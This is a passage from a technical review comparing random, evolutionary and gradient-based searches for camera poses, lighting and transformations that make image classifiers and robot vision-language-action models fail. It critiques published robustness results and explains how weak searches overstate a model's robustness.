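| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The last three classifiers are transformers, while those above them are convolutional networks. The transformers look the most fragile, but their lower accuracy may be the reason. Ranking the seven classifiers by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by resistance to the camera search. A classifier that gets 42% of ordinary images wrong probably has an error close to most of the images it gets right.

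The figures are also fairly imprecise, because each attack rate is an average over ten repeats with 20 images each. The standard error of the 71% is about 3 percentage points if the repeats used different images, and about 10 if they reused the same 20.

Random sampling would probably find failures here too, because ResNet18 gets 25% of new images of familiar objects wrong. But CMA-Search finds failures very close to the starting image. Madan and colleagues do not report a control that draws the same number of candidates from the initial Gaussian without moving or reshaping it, so it is unclear how much adapting the Gaussian helped.

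Adapting the covariance matrix may not have helped much, since the search stops after 15 generations. The matrix for ten camera parameters has 55 separate entries. With its usual default settings, CMA-ES draws ten candidates per generation at this size and replaces only a few per cent of the matrix each time. A run with those settings would use at most 150 queries, and the initial matrix would still make up more than half of the final one.

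That makes the initial matrix important, and the algorithm as printed gives every parameter the same initial spread. Unless the program rescales the parameters first, a spread of 1 is 1.5% of the range of the camera's field of view but half the range of each coordinate of its upward direction.

### A population can still get stuck

Madan and colleagues chose CMA-ES partly because it works well for local optimisation, which suits a search for failures close to the starting image. A population-based search can still be local, because ranking candidates that are all in one basin gives no information about other basins.

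In the earlier example with a shallow basin at 10° and a deeper one at 40°, a search that starts at 10° needs a candidate at least 14.2° higher to match its starting point. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 3°, ten draws have about a one in 100,000 chance of producing one. With a standard deviation of 10°, the chance is about 56%.

One successful draw doesn't move the whole population. Suppose the best three candidates are at 26°, 9° and 12°. The new mean is 15.7°, which is still in the shallow basin. But the 16° step to 26° keeps the spread wide, so the next generation has another good chance of crossing the ridge. If no candidate in the first generation crosses the ridge, the spread shrinks around 10° and the search becomes less and less likely to leave the basin.

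CMA-ES therefore benefits from a wide initial spread and from restarts, as greedy search does. Its results can also vary considerably between runs. Madan and colleagues ran CMA-Search ten times on a simple artificial dataset, against a single classifier that had resisted it. The attack rate averaged 14%, plus or minus 16 percentage points. Each run tested 1,000 points, so the random choice of points would explain only about one percentage point of that variation.

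### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A genetic algorithm combines candidates directly instead of fitting a distribution to them. Between rounds, selection removes poor candidates, crossover swaps some entries between two candidates, and mutation changes entries at random.

Crossover can make a change that greedy search cannot. In the earlier example with two colours and two angles, greedy search gets stuck at the blue beam at 30° (confidence 0.60). Crossing a blue beam at 60° (0.65) with a yellow beam at 30° (0.70) can produce the yellow beam at 60° (0.20), even though both parents are worse than the beam where greedy search stopped. But if every candidate in the population is the same blue beam, crossover changes nothing. Crossover can also separate a colour from the one angle at which it worked.

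*Adversarial Catoptric Light* (Hu and Shi, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to place a simulated patch of reflected light on a photograph. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses one for groups of small coloured dots. Both set the crossover rate to 0.7 and the mutation rate to 0.1, and both remove the worst tenth of the population in each round. The laser-spot method replaces that tenth with copies of the best tenth, which concentrates the search. The reflected-light method replaces it with new random candidates, which keeps some exploration going, like a small restart in every round.

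Hu and colleagues say that genetic algorithms avoid local optima, but they do not test this. When the dots had random colours, their attack succeeded on 75.8% of images, using 237.6 queries on average. They compare this with the greedy laser-beam search, which succeeded on 95.1% with 834 queries. The comparison is weak evidence about the two search methods, because dots and beams change a picture differently and the budgets were not equal.

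It isn't clear that the genetic algorithm produced the 75.8%. One passage describes using it to optimise the simulated dots, but another says the digital tests generated dots at random and the genetic algorithm was used for the physical trials. The results by colour fit random generation better. Green dots alone succeeded on 87.7% of images, and a thorough search over all colours should do at least as well, because it could choose green for every dot.

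Hu and Shi provide a more useful comparison, because they tested random patches of light with the same number of edges and the same intensity. The results for triangles, on 1,000 images that ResNet-50 initially labelled correctly, include:

| Intensity | Random | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 22.6% |
| 0.3 | 45.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.6 | 79.9% | 87.9% |
| 0.9 | 92.8% | 96.8% |

At an intensity of 0.6, the genetic algorithm used 184.9 queries on average. Hu and Shi don't say how many random patches they tried per image, so the result is hard to interpret. If random sampling used a similar number of queries, the genetic algorithm found failures on about 40% of the images that random sampling missed. If random sampling had only one draw per image, the genetic algorithm used well over a hundred extra queries to gain 8 points, and a few more random draws might have gained as much.

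At an intensity of 0.5, random triangles did slightly better (71.2% versus 69.8%). The 69.8% figure may be a mistake, because it is the same as the result for an intensity of 0.4.

A particle swarm changes its candidates in yet another way. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), a study by Zhong and colleagues of shadows cast on objects, draws on this method. Each candidate, or particle, has a position x and a velocity v, and remembers the best position it has visited. The standard update is

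v ← w·v + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(swarm's best − x), then x ← x + v

where w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle is at an angle of 40° with a velocity of −2°. Its own best angle is 35° and the swarm's best is 20°. With w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is −1.4 − 3 − 18 = −22.4°, so the particle moves to 17.6°.

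A particle moves to its new position whether or not the confidence falls, so it can cross a ridge that would stop a greedy search. As the particles gather around the swarm's best position, each gets closer to both its own best position and the swarm's, so its steps shrink. If the swarm's best position is a poor local optimum, the swarm can settle there.

None of the genetic-algorithm results includes a comparison with greedy search on the same kind of light and with the same search effort. The closest comparison between two evolutionary methods was done on pixels. Salamati and colleagues report that CMA-ES matched or beat a genetic algorithm on handwritten digits, both in the number of successes and in the size of the change. This may not hold for a handful of physical parameters.

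### Searching for a distribution

CMA-ES uses a distribution to find a good point. A search can also optimize the distribution itself, to find a region of settings that fool the classifier. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) did this for camera viewpoints in *ViewFool*. For each object, they trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns the object from photographs and renders new views of it. They then searched over three rotations and three shifts of the camera.

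The objective is to maximise

average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ · entropy of p

where p is the distribution and entropy measures how spread out it is. Without the entropy term (λ = 0), the best choice would put all the probability on the single viewpoint with the highest loss, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The entropy term rewards a wider distribution, which matters because nobody can place a real camera in exactly the planned position.

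Dong and colleagues used natural evolution strategies to improve p. For one parameter with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program draws values μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and measures the loss L at each value. The average of L·ε/σ estimates the slope of the average loss with respect to μ. Suppose σ is 1 and two draws, ε = +1 and ε = −1, give losses of 2.0 and 1.4. The estimated slope is (2.0 − 1.4)/2 = 0.3, so μ should increase. A similar formula widens the distribution when draws more than one standard deviation from the mean have higher losses than closer draws, and narrows it when they have lower losses.

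ViewFool follows the gradient of an average, which it can estimate using only queries. It could in principle compute derivatives through the rendering, but Dong and colleagues found that this would need more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400 × 400 image. Unlike CMA-ES, ViewFool gives each parameter its own spread and ignores correlations between parameters, so it cannot stretch its distribution along a valley that runs diagonally to the parameter axes.

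They tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects with 50 samples per step and 100 steps, or 5,000 queries per object. The results for ResNet-50, with the camera free to move and rotate, were:

| | Failures among 100 sampled viewpoints | Failures at the mean viewpoint | Same viewpoint, original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 54.0% | – | – |
| ViewFool, λ = 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ViewFool, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |

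The first row, which Dong and colleagues call random search, gives the failure rate for a single random viewpoint. For an object with that failure rate, five random viewpoints would include a failure 98% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that ViewFool finds regions where failures are much denser than average, but it doesn't show whether random sampling would miss failures.

The entropy term made those regions much wider. The standard deviation of the yaw angle rose from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the share of failing viewpoints fell by only 3.2 percentage points. Setting λ to 1 widened the distribution slightly further but lowered the share of failing viewpoints to 77%.

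Dong and colleagues also argue that the term helps the search escape poor local optima. The evidence is suggestive. Across two classifiers and three kinds of camera movement, the mean viewpoint fooled the classifier on one to seven more objects out of 100 with the term than without it.

The optimised viewpoints fooled the classifier on seven of eight real objects, with error rates between 81% and 100% across 100 video frames. The eighth object, an orange, was never misclassified, probably for the same reason that soccer balls resisted changes of pose. Ruan, Dong and colleagues later found that training classifiers on adversarial viewpoints made them more robust (*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, 2023).

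### Averaging over small changes

A search for a single point can also allow for imprecision by minimising the average confidence over small random changes in the parameters θ or the picture, rather than the confidence at θ alone. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

Suppose the confidence is 0.05 between 9.5° and 10.5°, 0.30 between 30° and 40°, and 0.90 at all other angles. In use, the angle may be off by up to 3° in either direction, with every error equally likely.

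| Planned angle | Confidence at that angle | Average within 3° |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 28° | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 35° | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A search on the plain confidence selects 10°, although five out of six actual angles would miss the dip. A search on the average selects 35°, where every permitted error stays inside the wide region.

Averaging can also make the search easier. The narrow dip at 10° becomes shallow, so it is less likely to trap a search that could do better elsewhere. Averaging also gives flat regions a slope, as in Fischer and Ritschel's method. At 28°, the average is already below 0.90. But if the range is too wide, a tester who wants to know whether any failure exists could miss a narrow one.

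Averaging over variations also takes many queries. A run of 150 candidates takes 3,000 queries if the search evaluates each candidate under 20 variations. The averages are still noisy. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the search cannot reliably rank two candidates whose averages differ by 0.03. Using the same 20 variations for every candidate usually makes the ranking more reliable. ViewFool doesn't need a separate set of variations for the camera's position, because it uses the same 50 samples to explore the range and estimate the average.

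A method can also use random variations without favouring wide regions. Hu and Shi define their objective as an average over changes in brightness, colour and position. But their published algorithm ranks candidates by the confidence on the unvaried picture, and applies a variation only after the label has changed. The published version can therefore use the variation to reject a fragile result, but not to steer the search away from it.

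### Vision-language and robot-control models

The same methods work on models that do more than name an object, as long as the search has a score for ranking candidates. Madan and colleagues used CMA-Search on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used a network to generate slightly shifted views of ImageNet photographs, so the search varied only three camera offsets. They found small shifts that changed CLIP's answer, but they give examples without a success rate.

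*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applied CMA-ES to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. It ran three separate searches in simulation. One varied an object's three rotation angles, another varied a light's position, radius and intensity, and the third moved an ordinary image, such as a barcode, across the table top.

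A robot's behavior has no single correct label, and an objective based only on success or failure would give every successful attempt the same score. Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded candidates for making the robot's movements differ from those in the unchanged scene. The robot can still complete the task with different movements, so they added a large bonus for candidates that made it fail.

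Each search tested 10 candidates in each of 50 iterations, or 500 in all. This takes far more computation than 500 queries to an image classifier, because finding out whether a task has failed requires simulating the whole attempt, with a new prediction at every step. The table gives average failure rates over four groups of tasks, with the rate under random settings first in each pair and the rate under optimised settings second.

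| Model | Unchanged scene | Object rotation | Light | Image on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0%, 83.0% | 38.0%, 63.0% | 33.0%, 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0%, 68.0% | 26.0%, 48.0% | 21.0%, 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5%, 88.0% | 12.5%, 34.5% | 14.3%, 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0%, 86.0% | 5.0%, 12.0% | 12.0%, 46.0% |

The optimised settings caused many more failures in every case, but the random figures again come from uniform draws without any selection, while CMA-ES could use 500 candidates to find a bad region. A comparison with equal search effort would try 500 random settings, keep the worst one and measure its failure rate on fresh attempts.

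A further experiment shows that the search did find unusual settings. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time under the optimised distribution of rotations. When Liu and colleagues made that distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as under random rotations. For the image on the table, widening the distribution reduced the rate from 75% to 17%, also matching the random result. The worst settings therefore occupy a small part of the range, and a guided search has the best chance of beating random draws when such settings are rare.

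The rotation results are harder to interpret as failures of vision. The search could turn an object to any orientation, including tipping a cup on its side, and some orientations may make the object harder for the robot to grasp. Changing the light or the image on the table leaves the physical task the same, so failures there are better evidence of a problem with the model's perception.

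## Gradient-based search and how it compares

Random, greedy and evolutionary searches use only the classifier's scores for the settings they have tried. A gradient method also calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then changes all the parameters at once in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Gradient methods are the standard way to attack pixels. For physical parameters, two published comparisons had opposite results. In one, ten random draws did far more damage than 200 gradient steps, while in the other, gradient descent beat random sampling.

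### From the loss back to the parameters

The loss depends on the parameters only through the picture, so its slope is a sum over all the values in the picture:

∂L/∂θ_i = Σ_p (∂L/∂I_p) · (∂I_p/∂θ_i)

Here L is the loss, θ_i is one parameter and I_p is one colour value. The classifier supplies the first factor, and the image-formation function supplies the second. The calculation for a horizontal shift of a picture with only two pixels, using invented numbers, looks like this:

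| | Brightness change per pixel of shift | Loss change per brightness level | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | +60 | +0.002 | +0.12 |
| Right pixel | −10 | −0.001 | +0.01 |

The products add up to 0.13, so shifting the picture by a tenth of a pixel raises the loss by about 0.013.

The second factor has 1.6 million entries for a 299 × 299 colour picture and six pose parameters. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* that a program never needs to write them all out. It starts with the loss's slope at each pixel and works backwards through the image-formation steps, which gives the slopes for all the parameters in a single pass.

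### Rotating and shifting a photograph

The simplest source of gradients is an image transformation that is itself differentiable. Engstrom and colleagues measure each pixel's position (u, v) from the centre of the picture and move it to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

where θ is the angle of rotation, and δu and δv are the shifts. The new positions usually fall between whole pixels, so the program blends the colours of the nearest ones. In one dimension, a point a fraction s of the way from a pixel of value a to a pixel of value b gets the value (1 − s)a + sb, and its slope is b − a. The +60 in the example could come from neighbouring pixels of 100 and 160. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of blending for their gradient attacks.

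These slopes are exact, but each applies only over a very small range. When a shift passes a whole pixel, the blend switches to a new pair of neighbours and the slope changes abruptly. One degree of rotation moves the content at the edge of a 299-pixel picture by about 2.6 pixels, so the slope there switches roughly every 0.4°, while the permitted range of rotation is 60°. Summing over many pixels smooths out some of these changes, but the gradient at one angle still gives little information about an angle 10° away.

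### Finite differences

Most renderers supply no derivatives. A searcher can still measure the slope by rendering the scene slightly to each side of the current setting:

∂L/∂θ_i ≈ [L(θ_i + h/2) − L(θ_i − h/2)] / h

Alcorn and colleagues used h = 0.001 for every parameter. Each parameter takes two renders, with all the others held fixed, so their nine parameters needed 18 renders per step. Using the three angles directly, instead of their cosines and sines, would have reduced this to 12.

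A large h averages over bends in the loss, while a small h magnifies rounding errors. If each loss value is off by about one millionth, the slope error is roughly 0.001 when h is 0.001, but roughly 1 when h is one millionth.

Finite differences do capture a surface coming into view, because they compare two complete images, but they measure the change unevenly. If an object turns by 0.001 radians, a part of its outline 100 pixels from the axis moves by at most a tenth of a pixel. For a shift of that size, a renderer that colours each pixel by what lies at its centre switches about one outline pixel in ten completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Each switched pixel therefore changes ten times as much as it should. These errors tend to cancel over a long outline, but over a short one the estimated slope can be far off.

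### Visibility edges in a differentiable renderer

A differentiable renderer calculates the slopes directly, and edges are its main difficulty. When a black object slides across a white pixel and covers a share c of it, the correct brightness is 255(1 − c), which falls by 255 for each pixel the object moves. But if the renderer checks only the pixel's centre, the brightness jumps from 255 to 0, with a slope of zero on both sides of the jump. Checking more points inside the pixel improves the picture, but the slope at each point is still zero. The gradient is therefore biased, meaning it stays wrong however many points the renderer checks.

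Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, corrects this by adding a separate term for edges. The slope of a pixel is then the sum of two parts:

- the average change in colour within the visible surfaces
- the difference in colour across each edge, multiplied by the speed at which the edge moves

For the black object, the first part is zero and the second is (0 − 255) × 1 = −255, which is correct. The renderer estimates the second part by choosing random points on edges and tracing light on both sides of the edge at each point. The same method works for shadow edges and for objects seen in reflections.

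This gradient is right on average but noisy, because the points are random. One nearly noise-free image of the derivatives took 1,024 samples per pixel and about five minutes on a graphics processor. In practice, Li usually takes four samples per pixel and lets the noise average out over many steps. Finite differences are much noisier in this kind of renderer, because dividing by a small h magnifies the random differences between two renders. To agree with the edge method to within 1%, finite differences used 1 million samples per pixel in a scene with two triangles, where the edge method used 16,000. In two other scenes, finite differences used 10 million and the edge method used 32,000.

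Some renderers introduce a small bias to gain speed or smoothness. Laine and colleagues blend the colours of neighbouring pixels wherever an outline passes between them. The amount of blending changes smoothly as the outline moves, which produces a gradient without random noise. Rendering an object with 308,170 triangles at 1,024 × 1,024 and calculating its gradients took less than 5 milliseconds. The estimate of how much of a pixel a diagonal edge covers can be off by an eighth of a pixel, and the method can miss outlines when the triangles are smaller than a pixel. The system also doesn't simulate shadows, so a search over a lamp's position would get gradients for the change in shading but not for the movement of shadows.

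Le Lidec and colleagues instead blur visibility with random noise. The gradient is then computed from a slightly inaccurate picture, in which some of the background shows through the object. Weaker noise gives a more accurate picture but a less reliable gradient. In their basic estimate, halving the noise roughly quadruples the gradient's variance. Subtracting the noise-free result from each sample reduces the variance, and eight samples were then enough for stable results in their pose tests. An attack using this method would need to check any failure found on a blurred picture against a sharp one.

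### Ten random draws against 200 gradient steps

Engstrom and colleagues started each gradient search from a random rotation and shift. Each search took 200 steps with a step size of 1% of the parameter range, and they moved any value that left the range back to the nearest limit. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | Unchanged images | One random draw | 200 gradient steps | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
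|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random transformations | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
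| ImageNet, trained on random transformations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

The gradient search did less damage than worst-of-10 in every row, although it used far more computation. A backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, judging by the training times that Engstrom and colleagues report. The 200 steps therefore take about as much computation as 400 ordinary queries, which is 40 times as much as worst-of-10 and about half as much as the grid.

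The gradient search starts from a random transformation. On the standard ImageNet classifier, one random transformation lowers accuracy to 63.39%, and the 200 gradient steps that follow lower it by only another quarter of a point. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy is 1.8 points higher after the gradient search than after a single random draw. Nearly all the accuracy loss on these two classifiers could have come from the random start.

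Engstrom and colleagues blame the search's failure on the many low local maxima in the loss, and their plots support this. But local maxima alone don't easily explain why the search achieves nothing, because climbing from a random point to the nearest peak should still push some images across the decision boundary.

The step size may be part of the problem. If each step is a fixed 1% of the range, 200 steps are enough to cross it, and the search should end close to a peak. But if the program multiplies each step by the slope, it may barely move on images that the classifier labels with high confidence, because the loss is nearly flat there. The program may also have returned its last point instead of its best one, a fault that Pintor and colleagues found in several attack libraries.

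Gradient search can make progress on some classifiers. Against the CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel attacks, it lowered accuracy by 25 points more than one random draw did, although ten random draws lowered it further. Training on pixel attacks tends to make the loss smoother, which would help a gradient search. This fits the explanation that the search gets stuck in local maxima, but a smoother loss would also make the search less sensitive to its step size.

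### Gradient descent on poses

Alcorn and colleagues got the opposite result when they looked for poses of 30 objects that Inception-v3 would give a particular wrong label. They tried 50 target labels per object and ran each method 50 times per target. All the methods began with the 300 random poses described earlier. Random sampling used these poses to narrow its range of depths, and the two gradient methods started from the best of them. Each method then had 100 steps. The results are medians over the object-target pairs.

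| Search | Target reached | Highest target probability | Renders after the first 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 78% | 0.29 | 100 |
| Descent with finite differences | 92% | 0.41 | 1,800 |
| Descent with renderer gradients | 32% | 0.22 | 100, with gradients |

The methods took the same number of steps, but after the shared start, finite-difference descent used 18 times as many renders as random sampling. If every random draw had the same chance of reaching the target, random sampling's success rate would rise from 78% after 100 draws to 92%, the rate for finite differences, after about 167. The number of draws needed could be much higher, because the narrowed range of depths sometimes excludes the target. Even so, the 14-point gap doesn't show that finite differences make better use of a fixed number of renders.

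The descent probably stayed fairly close to its starting pose. Its learning rate was 0.001, so over 100 steps it could move by at most a tenth of the average slope. With an average slope of 5 per radian, for example, the object would turn by at most half a radian, or about 29°. The random sample therefore had to include a promising pose for the descent to improve.

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32% for renderer gradients is not directly comparable with the other two results. The differentiable renderer needed different light settings, which they adjusted by hand until the pictures looked similar. It also lacked the other renderer's automatic subdivision of surfaces, so they subdivided each object beforehand. They still believe that finite differences give better gradients, and they mention preliminary tests, without giving figures, in which finite differences also did better within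 the differentiable renderer.

The renderer used, Kato and colleagues' Neural 3D Mesh Renderer (2018), may explain much of the poor result. According to Laine and colleagues, its gradients do not match the pictures it produces. Li demonstrates one such error with a flat surface that slides sideways under a fixed lamp. The bright spot under the lamp should stay still, so the gradients should be zero except at the surface's edges. The renderer instead estimates gradients from colour differences between nearby pixels, as though the bright spot moved with the surface. The same error could affect any object whose brightness varies because of the lighting.

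Alcorn and colleagues also tried six cameras at once, hoping that parts of the object hidden from one camera would be visible to another. At each step they followed the gradient from the camera with the lowest loss. The success rate fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat.

Modern differentiable renderers handle edges much better, so the 32% is weak evidence against renderer gradients in general.

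### Why the two studies differ

| | Engstrom and colleagues | Alcorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | a photograph | the pose of a rendered object |
| Variables | 3 | 9, describing 6 quantities |
| Goal | any wrong label | one chosen wrong label |
| Start of the gradient search | one random draw | best of 300 random draws |
| Source of the gradient | exact derivatives | finite differences |
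| Cost of the gradient steps | about 400 queries | 1,800 renders |
| Random sampling it competed with | 10 draws | 100 further draws |

The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in many ways. Whether the search needs a particular label or any wrong one probably matters a great deal, because a few random draws can often find some wrong label but seldom a particular one. The probability of a particular label can rise gradually as the pose improves, which gives the descent a gradient to follow.

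The starting point matters too. A gradient search that starts from one random draw has one chance to land on the slope of a useful peak, while the best of 300 draws is much more likely to be on one already. Finite-difference descent also had a much larger budget than its competitor, but Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search lost even though its budget was much larger than its competitor's.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running targeted and untargeted searches on the same objects, with the same starting points and computing time. Alcorn and colleagues report that their ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so the number of renders alone doesn't show how much computing time a search used. The 1,800 ordinary renders may have taken less time than the 100 renders with gradients.

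### Thousands of parameters

Gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows. With three parameters, a random direction is on average half as steep as the steepest one. With 2,256 parameters of similar scale, it is about 1.7% as steep. Finite differences recover the whole gradient, but the compute they need grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while a backward pass needs nearly the same amount regardless.

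Li used 2,256 parameters in a rendered scene with a stop sign, including the camera's pose, the light's intensity, the sun's position, and the sign's position and rotation. Most of the parameters must have been the positions of corner points on the sign's surface, because the other quantities need only a few numbers each. The search lowered the combined score that VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, gave to "street sign" and "traffic light". After 5 steps, the top label was "handrail". After 23 steps, neither original label was in the top five, and their combined score was below 5%.

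Finite differences would have needed 4,512 renders per step, or 103,776 for 23 steps. The edge-sampling renderer needed one render and a backward pass per step, although each render used 256 samples per pixel. The experiment shows that the gradients are usable in a large parameter space. It covers one scene and has no comparison with random sampling, so it doesn't show how hard this failure was to find. Li does not present the result as a robust attack, because rendered scenes differ statistically from real photographs.

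The renderer of Liu, Tao and colleagues can handle more than 100,000 variables, for which finite differences would take over 200,000 renders per step. They kept their changes to an object's shape extremely small, so that no part of the surface came into view or disappeared. This avoids the problem with edges but limits what the search can discover. It would not reveal, for example, that a classifier fails on an overturned bus. Alcorn and colleagues argue that such tiny changes in shape have much the same effect as repainting the surface.

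The type of parameter matters as well as the number. Changing the brightness of a light or the colour of a material doesn't move any outlines, so a renderer can calculate its gradient accurately without special treatment of edges. Zeng and colleagues' illumination map is this type of parameter, so errors at edges are unlikely to explain its low success rate against AlexNet. Moving a camera, an object or a lamp does require special treatment of edges, because outlines or shadows move too.

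A backward pass can also require too much memory, as it did for Dong and colleagues' neural renderer. They had only six camera parameters to search, so a query-based method was a reasonable substitute.

### Sampling widely before descending

A hybrid search uses random sampling to choose a region and gradients to improve a point within it. In the earlier example with a shallow basin at 10° and a deeper one at 40°, a single random start has about a 65% chance of landing in the deeper one. Drawing three angles and starting from the one with the lowest confidence takes only two extra queries and raises the chance to at least 89%, because any angle with a confidence below 0.40 must be in the deeper basin.

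The random point with the lowest confidence is also not always the best place to start. It may lie in a wide, shallow basin, while a narrower, deeper basin contains no random points or only one high on its side. Descending from several good points that lie far apart is therefore safer than descending only from the best one.

Laine and colleagues measured the benefit of a wide first phase on a task without a classifier. The program had to recover the orientation of a cube with coloured faces from a picture of it, by making its own render match. Many wrong orientations give the right outline with the colours on the wrong faces, and a small turn in any direction makes the match worse. They tested three methods, each with 100 random trials:

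| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with gradually decreasing random noise | 48.62° |
| Gradient-free search with decreasing noise, then gradient descent | 22.49° |
| The same, with random turns that preserve the cube's shape | 2.61° |

The averages mostly reflect how many trials got stuck. If every successful trial found the exact orientation and every failed one ended 180° away, the first method would have failed in 27% of trials and the second in about 12%. The actual failure rates were probably higher, since some wrong orientations are less than 180° from the right one.

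The last improvement came from knowing that the cube is symmetrical. A turn that maps the cube onto itself takes the search from one wrong arrangement of colours to another without passing through the poor matches in between. Searches for misclassified poses could use similar moves, such as turning a van to face the other way. The gain would probably be smaller, because few objects are as symmetrical as a cube.

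Another way to start broadly is to begin with small images. Li did this to avoid local minima when fitting 177 parameters of a rendered room to a photograph, increasing the image size from 64 × 64 pixels to 512 × 512 in eight stages. The method is harder to apply to a classifier, which may label a small image differently from a large one. The early stages could then lead towards settings that have no effect at full size.

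The experiment on rotations and shifts could have included a hybrid search with ten random starts and 20 gradient steps from each, which would take about as much computation as one start with 200 steps. If the program also checked the classifier's prediction at each starting point, this search would find every failure that worst-of-10 finds from the same ten draws, and the gradient steps might find more. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy would fall to about 20% or lower, compared with 62.69% for the single long run.

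## What a failed search shows about a model's robustness

The standard CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 62.69% under a gradient search, 20.13% under ten random draws and 2.80% under a grid search. Each figure is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at every permitted setting. This is because a search can miss failures, but it can't report false ones if the program checks the label of the picture it returns. The gap between the accuracy under a search and the worst-case accuracy is the share of images whose failures the search missed.

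Upper bounds from several searches can be combined into a tighter one by counting an image as robust only if it survives every search. The resulting accuracy is at most the lowest of the separate figures. The test should also include the unaltered image, because zero rotation and zero shift are permitted settings, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. When Engstrom and colleagues ran their gradient search against an ImageNet classifier trained on random rotations and shifts, it kept 66.05% accuracy, slightly more than its 65.96% on unaltered images. Their grid search reduced accuracy to 32.90%, so anyone who ran only the gradient search would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

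### A weak search can reverse a ranking

Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on rotations and shifts found by a gradient search, then attacked the classifiers with both a gradient search and the 775-point grid. The last row shows the results of training with an added penalty for inconsistent outputs.

| Training images | Unaltered | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed only | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
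| Original and transformed | 92.19% | 88.84% | 64.26% |
| Original and transformed, with penalty | 89.70% | 88.15% | 77.72% |

The classifier trained with the penalty ranks last under the gradient search but leads by 8 points under the grid search. Each figure is an average over five training runs with a standard error of at most 0.35 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these rankings. Yang and colleagues call the gradient result "a very loose upper bound" on the accuracy.

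The same gradient search works well for training. Combined with a different penalty, it produced a grid accuracy of 78.93%, the highest in the paper for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that training goes through the images about 100 times and starts a new search from a random point each time, whereas at test time each image gets only one search.

Testing a model with the search used to train it can also overstate its robustness. Barbany Mayor trained classifiers of handwritten digits on the worst of ten random transformations with six parameters. The classifiers kept 75.91% accuracy when tested with ten random draws, but only 39.58% with a hundred. These results give no reason to think accuracy would stop falling after a hundred draws.

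### Training on the worst of ten draws

Engstrom and colleagues tested their ImageNet defences with the grid, which is a harder test than the ten draws they trained on. The last column below is the share of initially correct images for which the grid found a failure, calculated from the first and third columns.

| Training | Unaltered | One random draw | Grid | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
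| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 58.6% |
| Random transformations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% | 50.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% | 30.7% |

Training on random transformations raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points, partly because the classifier lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Failures became less common among the images it still labelled correctly. Training on the worst of ten transformations did much better on both measures and lost no accuracy on unaltered images.

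The difference makes sense if most images fail on only a few transformations. If an image fails on 5% of them, one random draw has a 5% chance of hitting a failure, and ten draws have a 40% chance of hitting at least one. Training on the worst draw therefore corrects rare failures much more often. It also takes about six times as long, since each image needs ten forward passes to find the worst transformation before the usual update.

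Two upper bounds can't prove which of two models is more robust, because the grid may have missed more failures on one of them. But it would have to have missed many more to cancel a 21-point lead. On small images, the finer grid of Yang and colleagues lowered accuracy by at most 2.45 points, although nobody seems to have repeated that check on ImageNet, where the grid's shifts are 12 pixels apart. To settle the matter, someone would have to prove that the worst-of-10 classifier's accuracy can't fall below 31.42%.

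### Fewer failures or rarer ones

When Duan and colleagues retrained their classifier with random laser beams, the attack's success rate fell to 77.2% and its average number of queries roughly tripled. For some images, retraining may have removed every beam that fooled the classifier, or it may only have made such beams rarer, so that the search ran out of queries before finding one.

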